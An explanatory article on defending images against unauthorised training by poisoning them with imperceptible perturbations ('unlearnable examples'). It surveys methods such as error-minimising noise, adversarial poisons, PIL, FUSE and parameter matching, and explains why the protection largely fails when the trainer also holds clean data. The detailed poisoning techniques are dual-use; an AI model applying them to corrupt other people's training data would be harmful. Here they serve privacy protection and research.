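# Protecting data by poisoning it when the unauthorised trainer also holds clean data

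## What does it mean to defend data by poisoning it?

Data poisoning means altering training data so that a machine-learning model learns the wrong thing from it, or learns very little. Most people know it as an attack on somebody else's training set, but it can also be a defence. Before publishing images, a person or company can make changes to them that are too faint for a viewer to notice, so that anyone who trains a model on the images without permission gains little.

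Researchers call the altered images *unlearnable examples* and the methods for making them *availability attacks*, because these methods make data unavailable for training though anyone can still view it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) describes the aim as restricting unauthorised training while keeping the data useful to people and to authorised users. The intended effect depends on the model. A classifier, which assigns each image to a category, should do badly on new images after training on protected ones. An image generator should produce worse pictures, fail to adapt to a particular person or style, or go wrong during fine-tuning. The basic methods come from work on image classifiers.

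Those methods all assume that every image in the training set is protected. But Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, write that the protection disappears when protected images are mixed with clean ones, as often happens in practice.

### The owner and the exploiter

Suppose someone posts photographs of their face on social media. A company scrapes the photographs, adds them to pictures of thousands of other people, labels each with a name and trains a face recogniser on them. When a street camera later photographs the same person and the company runs the new picture through its model, the person would like the model not to recognise them.

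Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, tested this case by adding perturbations to the training photographs of 50 people in a dataset of 10,575. The recogniser trained on this dataset identified clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. Unauthorised use of face photographs is a real concern, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* by citing a press report that a private company had collected more than three billion face images without permission.

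Someone other than the person in the picture can add the perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) considers social media companies in this role. A platform could perturb every upload before publishing it, which would protect its users' privacy and its own advantage over competitors who scrape the site.

The literature has no settled names for the two sides. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, call the person who posts the photographs the defender and the scraper the attacker. Fowl and colleagues reverse the roles, calling the party that perturbs the data the attacker, or poisoner, and the party that trains on it the victim. Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, also treat the poisoner as the attacker, but they add two clearer names, data owner and data exploiter. *Protected data* means images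 that carry the owner's perturbations, and *clean data* means images that do not.

The owner can perturb the data only once, before uploading it, and does not know what kind of network the exploiter will use or how the exploiter will train it. The exploiter is usually assumed to have limits too. Liu and colleagues assume that the exploiter holds the whole protected dataset but has neither the clean originals nor the perturbations. An exploiter who has been scraping the web for years may well break that assumption.

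### The owner's problem as an optimisation

The owner chooses perturbations, and the exploiter then trains a model on the result. The owner wants that finished model to be as inaccurate as possible on ordinary images. Written as mathematics, this is one optimisation problem nested inside another:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x),\,y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

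The symbols have the following meanings:

- $x_i$ is one of the owner's $n$ images and $y_i$ is its correct label, such as "dog". The owner leaves the labels alone.
- $\delta_i$ is the perturbation for that image, so $x_i+\delta_i$ is the version that goes online.
- $f_\theta$ is the exploiter's model. The letter $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\theta^*$ for their values when training ends.
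- $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label.
- $P$ is the distribution that images of this kind come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over new, clean images from it.
- $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*, the most that the owner allows.

The first line describes the owner, who wants the exploiter's trained parameters to give a high loss on clean images. The second line describes the exploiter, who picks the parameters that give the lowest loss on the protected images. The sum in the second line runs over protected images only, so the problem leaves out any clean data that the exploiter holds from elsewhere.

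The usual budget is 8/255, which means that no pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, may change by more than eight. Researchers generally treat such a change as invisible. Protection depends heavily on the budget. Fowl and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network. The trained model got 6.25% of clean test images right when the budget was 8/255 and 40.14% when it was 4/255. CUDA, a method that blurs each class of images with its own random filter, also protects less when its changes are smaller. Its original version changes pixels by about 22/255 on average. When Liu and colleagues clipped the changes to 8/255, the exploiter's accuracy rose from about 25% to 87%, leaving little protection.

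Solving the nested problem exactly is impractical for neural networks because, as Fowl and colleagues explain, each improvement to the perturbations would require the owner to run the whole of training and then work backwards through every step. The owner also doesn't have the exploiter's model. Most methods therefore solve an easier problem on a *surrogate model*, a network that the owner runs locally in place of the unknown one. This relies on perturbations made against one network also working against others, which they largely do when every image is protected. Noise that Huang and colleagues made with a ResNet-18 also held a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 to about 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a VGG-11, an older design, to 29%. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) separates these surrogate-based methods from heuristic ones, which plant a misleading pattern in the images directly.

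### Three ways to make the perturbations

Huang and colleagues start from the fact that a network learns by correcting its errors. If an image already produces almost no error, training on it changes almost nothing. They therefore look for *error-minimising noise*, which makes the image look solved. Their objective drops the owner's maximisation and minimises twice:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f'_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

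Here $f'$ is the surrogate. In the CIFAR-10 version, the surrogate trains for ten steps on the perturbed images. The procedure then moves each image's perturbation 20 small steps in directions that lower the surrogate's loss, trimming it back whenever it exceeds the budget. The two stages alternate until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. The surrogate trains only briefly in each round, presumably so that the noise lowers the loss before it has learned much from the pictures.

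A ResNet-18 reached 94.77% accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10, but 19.93% when trained on the protected version. Random guessing would give 10%. Huang and colleagues also made a class-wise form, in which all images in a class share one perturbation. It protected the data slightly better, though they warn that shared noise is easier to expose.

Fowl and colleagues instead make the error larger. They use adversarial examples, which are images with small perturbations that cause a trained network to misclassify them. They train a network on clean data, freeze it, and adjust each image for 250 steps to raise that network's loss. In a targeted variant, they push every image of one class towards another chosen class. For example, all the dog images acquire faint features that the network associates with cats, but keep the label "dog". A model trained on these images learns to associate cat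 features with the label "dog", so it labels a clean photograph of a cat "dog".

Two checks support this account. A ResNet-18 reached 99.99% accuracy on the perturbed training images but only about 6% on the clean originals of those images. When Fowl and colleagues kept the perturbed images but replaced each label with the class the frozen network predicted, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, which suggests that the perturbed images contained plenty of usable information but had the wrong labels for it. Huang and colleagues had earlier found that this kind of error-maximising noise did not work when each image had its own perturbation. Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to the number of steps used to perturb each image, which was 20 in the earlier test and 250 in the later one.

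Yu and colleagues create their patterns without using a surrogate or the images. They draw random points in clusters, one per class, far enough apart that flat boundaries separate them. They stretch each coordinate into a small square patch so the pattern survives the random cropping and flipping that trainers routinely apply. Then they reduce the pattern's strength until it is inconspicuous and add it to the photographs. This takes a few seconds on one processor core, and the added patterns cut ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.69% to 13.54%.

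These numbers are not a reliable ranking of the methods, because the order changes with the training set-up. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison, their adversarial poisons protected the data better, cutting the model's accuracy to 6.25%, against 19.85% for error-minimising noise. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite order, with accuracies of 13.20% for error-minimising noise and 22.51% for targeted adversarial poisons. It also shows that protection can fail even when every image is protected. In adversarial training, the trainer perturbs each image so that the model stops reacting to small changes. With perturbations of only 2/255, this raised the accuracy of a model trained on error-minimising noise from 13.20% to 71.43%.

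### Shortcuts

Methods that raise the loss and methods that lower it have much the same effect, which suggests that they work for a common reason. Yu and colleagues argue that both create a *shortcut*, a feature that goes with the label in the training data, is easier to learn than the real content, and is absent or useless later. Protective perturbations add shortcuts on purpose, but shortcuts also arise by accident. If most photographs of cows show grass, a network may learn to identify cows by the grass and then miss a cow on a beach.

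To test the idea, Yu and colleagues took the perturbations from several methods and used a linear model to predict each image's label from the perturbation alone. A linear model only adds up weighted pixel values, so it can learn only simple patterns. It fitted the perturbations with between 91.5% and 100% accuracy, but reached only 49.9% on the clean photographs. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports a similar figure for clean photographs, 46.53%. A network trained on perturbed photographs relies on the perturbations because they are easier to learn than the photographs' content, so it performs poorly on images without them.

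The success of the random clusters shows that a simple pattern of this kind is enough to protect data, but not every protection has one. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) gives the counterexample of autoregressive perturbations, which compute each pixel of the noise from its neighbours. They protect data well, even though a linear model fits them with only 39.58% accuracy.

A later experiment by Liu and colleagues helps to reconcile the two findings. They trained networks on protected data, then tested them on clean images to which they had added perturbations taken at random from training images. A network that had learned the noise should predict the class the noise came from, whatever the image shows. With autoregressive perturbations, this happened 99.52% of the time. So the shortcut seems to exist, and it only has to be easy to learn for the kind of network that the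 exploiter trains. The figure was about 18% for a method that Fu and colleagues designed to withstand adversarial training, so shortcuts probably do not explain every case.

A shortcut also limits the protection to a particular task. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* finds that current methods make images nearly useless for training a single classifier but fail to protect them when the exploiter trains for several tasks.

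### What clean knowledge an exploiter may hold

All the accuracies so far, except those in the face experiment, are for exploiters who have only protected data. An exploiter can get clean knowledge in four forms, each of which weakens the owner's position differently.

- The exploiter may have other samples from the same distribution, such as pictures of dogs by photographers who protect nothing. This is *extra clean data*. The owner cannot see it. Yu and Sakuma suggest that the owner collect similar images, or set aside some of its own, as *proxy clean data* with which to imitate what the exploiter has.
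- The exploiter may have older, unprotected copies of the owner's own items. Fowl and colleagues mention scraping that took place before the owner began to use protection. Someone who starts to perturb their photographs today can do nothing about last year's.
- The exploiter may have matched pairs, meaning the same item in a protected and an unprotected version. Subtracting one from the other reveals the perturbation. This is *protection leakage*. Yu and colleagues point to the danger when many images share one perturbation, since a leak from any of them could let the exploiter clean all the rest. For that reason they prefer a different perturbation for every image.
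- The exploiter may start from a pretrained model, which somebody else has already trained on clean images. The exploiter then needs no clean images at all, because the parameters already contain what the earlier training extracted from them. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) deals with the vulnerability of unlearnable examples to pretraining.

The face experiment shows how much the protection depends on which form of clean data the exploiter has. The training set held clean photographs of 10,525 people but none of the 50 protected people, and the model failed to name those 50. Huang and colleagues then tested whether the same model could tell if two photographs showed the same person. It still performed well on the protected people, though less well than on the others, because it had learned from everyone else what distinguishes one face from another and could apply that to faces it had never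 properly learned. Huang and colleagues note that about a quarter of the identities in the dataset would be enough to train a good extractor of facial features.

### Two goals an owner may have

Owners, and the researchers who work on their behalf, may have either of two goals. The first is for the protected data to add nothing. Liu and colleagues define this by example: if 30% of a training set is clean and 70% is protected, the model should perform as if it had trained on the clean 30% alone. Success is measured against the *clean-only baseline*, the accuracy that the exploiter would reach using only its extra clean data. The second goal is for the protected data to do harm and pull the model below that baseline. Yu and Sakuma pursue this goal and count lower accuracy on clean test images as greater success for the owner.

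An owner may want protected data to contribute nothing to a model, or may want it to spoil the model. These goals are hard to tell apart when the *protection ratio*, the share of the training set that is protected, is 100%. With no clean data the baseline is random guessing, so a fall in accuracy from 94% to about 10% satisfies both. In a mixed set the difference is clear. Suppose that an exploiter reaches 85% with clean data alone and still reaches 85% after adding a large protected collection. The protected data has contributed nothing, which fully meets the first goal, but it has not spoiled the model at all.

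Liu and colleagues prefer that protected data contribute nothing to a model, because they consider low accuracy a poor sign that the model has failed to learn. A model that consistently labels cats as dogs has still learned a lot about cats. The relabelling test by Fowl and colleagues supports this, since changing only the labels recovered most of the lost accuracy. They acknowledge that an exploiter could not easily do the same, because it would need the frozen network, which can't be made without the clean data.

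The right goal depends on what the owner wants to prevent. A person who does not want a face recogniser to identify them needs only for their photographs to contribute nothing to training, provided that the exploiter has no clean photographs of them and does not need to learn their face to compare it. A platform or an artist who hopes to discourage scraping altogether may need more, because if protected images merely add nothing, an exploiter can scrape everything and lose only some computing time.

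## Why does protection fail when clean data is added?

An exploiter who already holds enough clean images does not need the protected ones. A model can learn what a dog looks like from the clean photographs, regardless of what it learns from the protected ones. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing models trained on mixtures of clean and protected images with models trained on the clean images alone.

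### Accuracy at each protection ratio

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Liu and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of them with protected versions, trained a ResNet-18 for 100 passes through the mixture, and measured its accuracy on clean test images.

They did this for eight methods. Five are familiar: error-minimising noise, Fu and colleagues' robust version of it, targeted adversarial poisons, Yu and colleagues' random clusters, and autoregressive perturbations. NTGA derives its perturbations from a mathematical model of how very wide networks train. SEP uses snapshots of one network saved at different points in its training. PIL (Perturbation-Induced Linearization), Liu and colleagues' own method, needs only a linear model as its surrogate.

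| Method | 10% protected | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 92.70 | 88.72 | 89.45 | 82.99 | 82.15 | 70.37 | 24.82 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 91.89 | 91.76 | 89.03 | 86.93 | 79.80 | 74.86 | 23.24 |
| Targeted adversarial poisons | 91.55 | 88.81 | 89.79 | 87.35 | 83.92 | 80.40 | 19.11 |
| Random clusters | 92.66 | 92.33 | 88.74 | 85.80 | 81.62 | 74.30 | 23.92 |
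| NTGA | 91.48 | 91.44 | 89.61 | 85.00 | 81.13 | 71.49 | 30.22 |
| SEP | 91.53 | 91.05 | 90.01 | 86.99 | 85.70 | 82.47 | 8.94 |
| Autoregressive perturbations | 92.96 | 92.37 | 90.62 | 87.39 | 84.96 | 79.55 | 17.57 |
| PIL | 92.95 | 91.20 | 89.34 | 83.72 | 82.26 | 76.97 | 12.87 |

The figures are the percentages of clean test images that the model classified correctly. The figures for 100% come from a separate experiment. A ResNet-18 trained only on clean images scored about 92%.

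With half of the images protected, the exploiter's model loses only one to three percentage points of accuracy. With 90% protected, it is still right at least 70% of the time. Protecting the last 5,000 images lowers accuracy by another 41 to 74 points, depending on the method.

A method's strength when all the data is protected is also a poor guide to its strength in a mixture, so an owner who relies on it could easily choose the wrong method. SEP was the strongest method when every image was protected, giving the lowest accuracy, but the weakest when 90% were protected. NTGA was the weakest at 100% and the second strongest at 90%.

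### Comparison with the clean-only baseline

Most of the fall from 92% to 75% comes from the exploiter having fewer clean images, rather than from damage done by the protected ones. At a protection ratio of 90%, only 5,000 clean images remain, and a model trained on so few does worse than one trained on 50,000 even if nobody adds anything harmful.

When PIL protected 90% of the images, the model trained on the mixture reached 74.81% accuracy, and the model trained on the 5,000 clean images alone reached 68.78%. (The table gives 76.97% for the same mixture, apparently from another run.) Adding the 45,000 protected images therefore raised the exploiter's accuracy by about six points. When PIL protected 50% of the images, the gain was about two points, from 87.69% to 89.73%.

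In another version of the comparison, Liu and colleagues resampled the clean images until the clean-only training set was as large as the mixture of clean and protected images. With 40% of the original images left clean, the clean-only model reached 88.56% accuracy, and including the protected 60% added almost nothing to this. The accuracies with and without protected images stayed close throughout, and fell steeply only once more than 80% of the images were protected and too few clean images remained.

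The other seven methods gave similar results. Across all eight methods and nine ratios, training on the mixture did better than training on the clean images alone in 61 of 72 comparisons. The largest shortfall was 2.65 points, for robust error-minimising noise at 60%.

Small differences deserve little weight because the baseline varies. Liu and colleagues report a separate clean-only result beside almost every method, and at 90% these results range from 68.78% to 77.96%, although each model had the same number of clean images. They give no error bars. The results are good evidence that protected images seldom hurt the exploiter much, but weaker evidence of how much each method helps.

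Liu and colleagues also estimated how many extra clean images would have been as useful as the protected ones. Starting from 5,000 clean images, an exploiter who added 45,000 images protected with PIL gained less than one who added 5,000 new clean ones. On average, each protected image was therefore worth less than a ninth of a clean one. At every ratio they tried, all the protected images together were worth no more than an additional 20% of clean data.

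### One training step on a mixture

Liu and colleagues use a short calculation about a single training step to explain why the protected images don't interfere with the clean ones.

Let $\alpha$ be the protection ratio. Let $L_c(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on the clean images in the training set, and $L_u(\theta)$ its average loss on the protected images. The exploiter cannot tell the two kinds apart, so it minimises the loss over all of them, which is the weighted average

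$$L(\theta)=\alpha L_u(\theta)+(1-\alpha)L_c(\theta).$$

The *gradient* of a loss, written $\nabla L$, is a list of numbers with one entry for each parameter. Together they give the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)=\theta_t-\eta\big[\alpha\nabla L_u(\theta_t)+(1-\alpha)\nabla L_c(\theta_t)\big].$$

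Here $t$ counts the steps and $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, which sets their size.

For a short enough step, the change in the clean loss is approximately the clean gradient multiplied by the movement of the parameters. The multiplication is a dot product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree, negative when they conflict and zero when they are at right angles. Substituting the step into it gives

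$$L_c(\theta_{t+1})-L_c(\theta_t)\approx-\eta\big[\alpha\,\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2\big].$$

The clean images contribute the progress in the term with $\|\nabla L_c\|^2$, the squared length of the clean gradient. The protected images affect progress only through $\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u$, the dot product of the clean gradient and the gradient on the protected images.

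Liu and colleagues then assume that the two gradients are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, throughout training. The dot product is then zero, and what remains is their Theorem 1:

$$L_c(\theta_{t+1})-L_c(\theta_t)\approx-\eta(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2.$$

A training step on the mixed data has the same result as an ordinary step on the clean data with the learning rate multiplied by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the protected fraction of the training set. The protected images slow the learning from clean images but do not change its direction. If 80% of the training set is protected, each step makes one fifth as much progress as a step on clean data alone.

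The exploiter can recover that progress by taking more steps, and may do so without trying. A training set that is 80% protected is five times as large as its clean part, so one pass through the whole set takes five times as many steps as a pass through the clean part, if each step uses the same number of images. Each step is a fifth as effective, so the total progress is about the same.

### How strongly would protected data have to oppose clean data?

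If the gradients are assumed to be orthogonal, the exploiter necessarily succeeds, so it is worth considering gradients that are not. Liu and colleagues do not cover this case, but the condition for it can be derived by rearranging their equation. The figures calculated from that condition are arithmetic, not experimental results.

Suppose that the protected gradient points partly against the clean one. Measure the opposing part as a multiple of the clean gradient's length and call it $\kappa$:

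$$\kappa=-\frac{\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u}{\|\nabla L_c\|^2}.$$

If $\kappa=1$, the protected gradient contains a part that is exactly as long as the clean gradient and points the opposite way. Putting $\kappa$ into the equation before the assumption gives

$$L_c(\theta_{t+1})-L_c(\theta_t)\approx-\eta\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2\big[(1-\alpha)-\alpha\kappa\big].$$

The clean loss stops falling when the bracket reaches zero, which happens when

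$$\kappa=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Anything above this value makes the clean loss rise. For three protection ratios the arithmetic is:

| Protection ratio | Calculation | Opposing part needed to cancel a clean step |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 / 0.2 | 4 times the clean gradient |
| 40% | 0.6 / 0.4 | 1.5 times the clean gradient |
| 80% | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.25 times the clean gradient |

When 20% of the images are protected, there are four clean images for every protected one, so each protected image has to cancel the effect of four clean ones. When 80% are protected, there are four protected images for every clean one, so fairly weak opposition from each would be enough if it were sustained.

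Protection is difficult to maintain with methods that make images easy to learn. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the protected images produce almost no error, so their gradients are likely to be small, while the clean images keep producing large gradients until the model has learned their content.

### How well the assumption holds

Liu and colleagues checked the assumption by measuring the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. By the tenth pass through the data, the cosine was between −0.093 and 0.006 for all eight methods, so the gradients were nearly at right angles. This is not very surprising, because a network has millions of parameters, and two unrelated directions in a space of that many dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle apart.

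The assumption fails early in training. The cosines were between 0.62 and 0.73 before training and above 0.99 for five of the eight methods after the first pass, so protected and clean images were pushing the model in almost the same direction. For autoregressive perturbations, the cosine was still 0.97 in the fourth pass. This early agreement helps the exploiter because the protected images then add to the progress on clean ones.

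It may also explain why training on mixtures tends to give slightly better results than training on the clean data alone. In the third pass, targeted adversarial poisons, SEP and autoregressive perturbations had the highest cosines, all above 0.84. The same three methods left the exploiter with the highest accuracy at a ratio of 90%, between 79.55% and 82.47%. Eight methods and single runs are too little evidence to establish the connection, but it fits the earlier finding that adversarial poisons contain plenty of usable information under the wrong labels.

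The gradients from the protected and clean data were hardly ever strongly opposed. The lowest cosine between them that Liu and colleagues recorded was −0.228, for SEP in the seventh pass, and it was back near zero two passes later. If the two gradients were equally long, cancelling a clean step with 80% of the data protected would take a cosine of −0.25.

These measurements come from models trained only on protected data, and each compares protected images with their clean originals. In a real mixture, the exploiter's clean images are different pictures from the protected ones, and training on them changes the model's parameters and therefore both gradients, so the cosines could differ.

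The calculation has limits too, even if the gradients are orthogonal:

- It treats the loss as a straight slope over the length of a step. The approximation gets worse as the learning rate grows, and the experiments began with a rate of 0.1.
- It leaves out momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next. Liu and colleagues used momentum in their experiments.
- It covers one step at a time. The protected images still move the parameters sideways, so the next clean gradient is taken from a different place. Thousands of such shifts could lead to a different final model.
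- It concerns the loss on the exploiter's own clean training images, while the owner cares about accuracy on new ones.

For these reasons, the theorem explains the experimental results but doesn't prove that they must always occur. A data owner could still target the whole course of training instead of a single step, as Yu and Sakuma do with a method called parameter matching.

### What the model learns from the protected part

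Training on protected images may teach a model little about dogs and cats, but Liu and colleagues propose that it makes the network behave more like a linear model. They call this effect *linearisation*, and PIL is designed to cause it directly.

PIL begins by training a linear classifier on the owner's clean images. It then adjusts each perturbation with two aims. The classifier should be able to predict the image's label from the perturbation alone, and it should find nothing useful in the image once the perturbation is applied. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and perturbation $\delta$, PIL minimises

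$$\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_{\mathrm{lin}}(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x-\delta),u\big).$$

$L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the classifier's prediction is from $u$, which gives every class equal probability. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.9, so the objective puts most of its weight on the shortcut. The owner publishes $x-\delta$.

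Nearly all of the protection comes from the shortcut. A ResNet-18 trained on fully protected CIFAR-10 reached 13.12% accuracy when Liu and colleagues used only the shortcut part of the formula, but 90.71% when they used only the part that hides the content, which gave no protection.

Liu and colleagues used an attack called the fast gradient sign method to test whether networks become more linear. The attack changes every pixel of a test image by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the model's loss. It works best on a model whose output changes in a nearly straight line as the pixels change, so they take a large fall in accuracy as a sign of linearity.

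When PIL protected half of the training set, changes of only 1/255 cut the model's accuracy from 89.73% to 45.33%. The corresponding model trained only on clean data fell from 87.69% to 59.69%. All eight methods made the drop larger than it was with clean data alone, by between 9.60 and 25.44 percentage points.

Vulnerability to this attack is an indirect measure of linearity, however. A model trained on the protected images has learned to rely on faint patterns, so it should be easy to fool with other faint patterns whether or not it has become more linear. We would therefore expect the same result if the shortcut account were correct.

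On either reading, a network trained on a mixed set seems to learn both the easy pattern and the content of the images. It can use the pattern to classify images that carry one, but it can reduce the loss on clean images only by learning what they show. A clean test image carries no pattern, so the network classifies it by its content. The exploiter ends up with a model that is about as accurate on ordinary images as one trained only on the clean data, but more vulnerable to tampered ones.

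### Later methods in the same comparison

The methods in Liu and colleagues' table may be too weak, and better perturbations might still work when the protected data is mixed with clean data. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a considerably stronger protection and tested it at the same ratios.

Cai and colleagues started from a weakness in earlier methods. Most protective perturbations work through an image's fine detail, called high frequencies, rather than its coarse shapes, called low frequencies. A *low-pass filter* blurs the image slightly, removing fine detail and much of the protection with it. When the researchers filtered fully protected CIFAR-10 images before training, accuracy under random clusters rose from 13.54% to 54.16%.

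FUSE trains a small network to generate perturbations that work at every frequency. At each step, it deletes a random band of frequencies from the perturbed image and requires the rest to remain unlearnable. It also rewards perturbations spread evenly over the frequencies, and it links the coarse and fine parts of the image so that both mislead the classifier in the same way. With every image protected, a ResNet-18 reached 9.41% accuracy without a filter and 10.13% with one. Three methods designed to clean protected images raised the accuracy only to between 10.50% and 25.07%.

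Despite this, an exploiter with clean data did about as well as before. With 90% of the images protected by FUSE, the model reached 82.93% accuracy, against 82.64% when trained on the clean images alone. With 70% protected, accuracy was about one point lower than with the clean images alone (85.38% against 86.44%), and with 50% protected the two were almost equal. So FUSE removes nearly all of the small benefit that other protected images give, but does not lower accuracy any further.

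*When Priors Backfire* reports the same comparison for its own method, BAIT, which ties perturbations to wrong labels. The exploiter's models all start from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and this pretraining alone weakens most protections. The table below gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 90%. It also covers two other methods, Transferable Unlearnable Examples (TUE) and Game Unlearnable Examples (GUE).

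| Training data | Cai and colleagues, no filter | Cai and colleagues, low-pass filter | *When Priors Backfire*, pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images alone | 82.64 | 75.49 | 67.57 |
| With error-minimising noise | 85.21 | 83.28 | 77.28 |
| With random clusters | 85.73 | 85.32 | 74.91 |
| With TUE | 85.39 | 85.03 | 82.97 |
| With GUE | 83.12 | 85.78 | 74.50 |
| With FUSE | 82.93 | 77.76 | not tested |
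| With BAIT | not tested | not tested | 71.88 |

Figures are comparable only within the same column. The clean-only baseline is 82.64% in one column and 67.57% in another, and it was also below 82.64% in Liu and colleagues' runs, although all used a tenth of the same dataset. The training set-up evidently matters a great deal when data is scarce.

The filtered baseline is also doubtful. With 90% of the images clean and no protected ones, Cai and colleagues report 85.39% accuracy after filtering, compared with 90.41% for the full clean set. Without the filter, the same reduction in data lowers accuracy by less than one point. If the filtered baseline is too low, the protected images appear more useful than they are.

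Even so, the exploiter's accuracy at this ratio is above the baseline for every method in all three columns. Under pretraining, it is 15 points above with TUE and four points above with BAIT. At lower ratios, a few mixtures fall below the baseline, by at most about one point in Cai and colleagues' results and half a point in *When Priors Backfire*.

When clean data is added, protection fails mainly for an owner who wants the protected data to spoil the model. No method in these experiments pulls the accuracy of a model trained on mixed data clearly below what the clean images would have achieved alone. The methods work fairly well if the owner only wants the protected data to contribute nothing. FUSE comes very close to this, and an image protected with PIL contributes a small fraction of what a clean one does. The weaker methods let models learn more from protected images, especially if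 the models are pretrained. The high accuracy that remains is mostly accuracy the exploiter could have had from the clean data alone.

### Protecting one class completely

A protection ratio for the whole training set doesn't show how the protected images are distributed across classes. In the experiments so far, they were spread over all ten classes, so the exploiter always had clean examples of each. The result is quite different when all the protected images belong to one class.

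Liu and colleagues protected every picture of a bird in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean. Birds make up a tenth of the training set, and protecting a tenth of the images spread over all classes has almost no effect. The model remained confident and accurate on the other classes, but its predictions for birds were highly uncertain and close to random.

When Cai and colleagues repeated the test with FUSE, accuracy on clean photographs of birds dropped to nearly 0%. Protecting several classes at once had the same effect on each of them and left the unprotected classes largely unharmed. Although the model mistook birds for other things, it rarely made the reverse error.

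The shortcut explains this pattern. The model has learned to predict "bird" when the perturbation is present. A clean photograph of a bird has no perturbation, so the model assigns it to whichever other class it most resembles. Clean pictures of cats and aeroplanes also lack the perturbation, so the model is unlikely to classify them as birds.

These experiments are consistent with the results for mixtures. The protection ratio within the bird class is 100%, so the clean-only baseline for birds is zero, because an exploiter with no clean pictures labelled "bird" could not learn to use that label. The protected pictures added almost nothing to that baseline, just as they added little to the baselines for mixtures.

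In face recognition, each person is a separate class, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. A person's protection therefore depends much more on whether the exploiter has clean photographs of them than on how much of the whole training set is protected. Even a few clean photographs may be enough to weaken it. When 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images were protected, the exploiter still had about 500 clean images per class and reached 69% to 83% accuracy by training on those alone.

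## Can an owner simulate the missing clean data and optimise against the training run?

Most protections fail when mixed with clean data partly because their designers optimised them for an exploiter who trains only on protected data. An owner could instead collect ordinary images, mix them with the protected ones, and adjust the perturbations until a model trained on the mixture performs badly. *Parameter Matching Attack* (Yu and Sakuma, 2024) presents a method based on this idea. It is an earlier version of *Beyond Full Poisoning*, and some results differ between the two.

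Yu and Sakuma consider an exploiter who scrapes one platform that protects every upload and others that protect none, then trains a model from scratch. They assume the owner can draw its proxy clean data from the same distribution as the exploiter's images.

### Why adding clean data to the usual objective fails

The simplest approach is to keep the owner's usual problem and add the proxy clean data to the exploiter's half of it. If $R$ is the set of images that the owner will publish and $C$ is the set of proxy clean images, the problem becomes

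$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x),y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Yu and Sakuma report that extending earlier methods in this way did not work, and they offer a hypothesis for why. The proxy images come from $P$, the same distribution on which the owner measures the damage. In the lower line, the parameters are therefore optimised to lower the loss on clean images, while in the upper line the perturbations are optimised to raise it.

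The owner and the exploiter have opposing goals even when every image is protected, so that conflict alone can't be the obstacle. A model can fit a fully protected set using only the shortcut, but to fit a mixture it must also learn the content of the clean images. The owner is then optimising towards parameters that the exploiter's training is unlikely to reach.

### A bad model to aim for

Yu and Sakuma replace the maximisation with a target. They define a *destination model*, a deliberately bad model, and choose perturbations that bring the exploiter's model as close to it as possible:

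$$\min_\delta\ d\big(\theta^*,\theta_{\mathrm{des}}\big).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is still the result of training on the mixture, $\theta_{\mathrm{des}}$ are the destination model's parameters, and $d$ measures the distance between the two.

The destination model trains on the proxy clean images with their correct labels and on the owner's unperturbed images with wrong ones:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{des}}\in\arg\min_\theta\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\ell(f_\theta(x),g(y))\Big].$$

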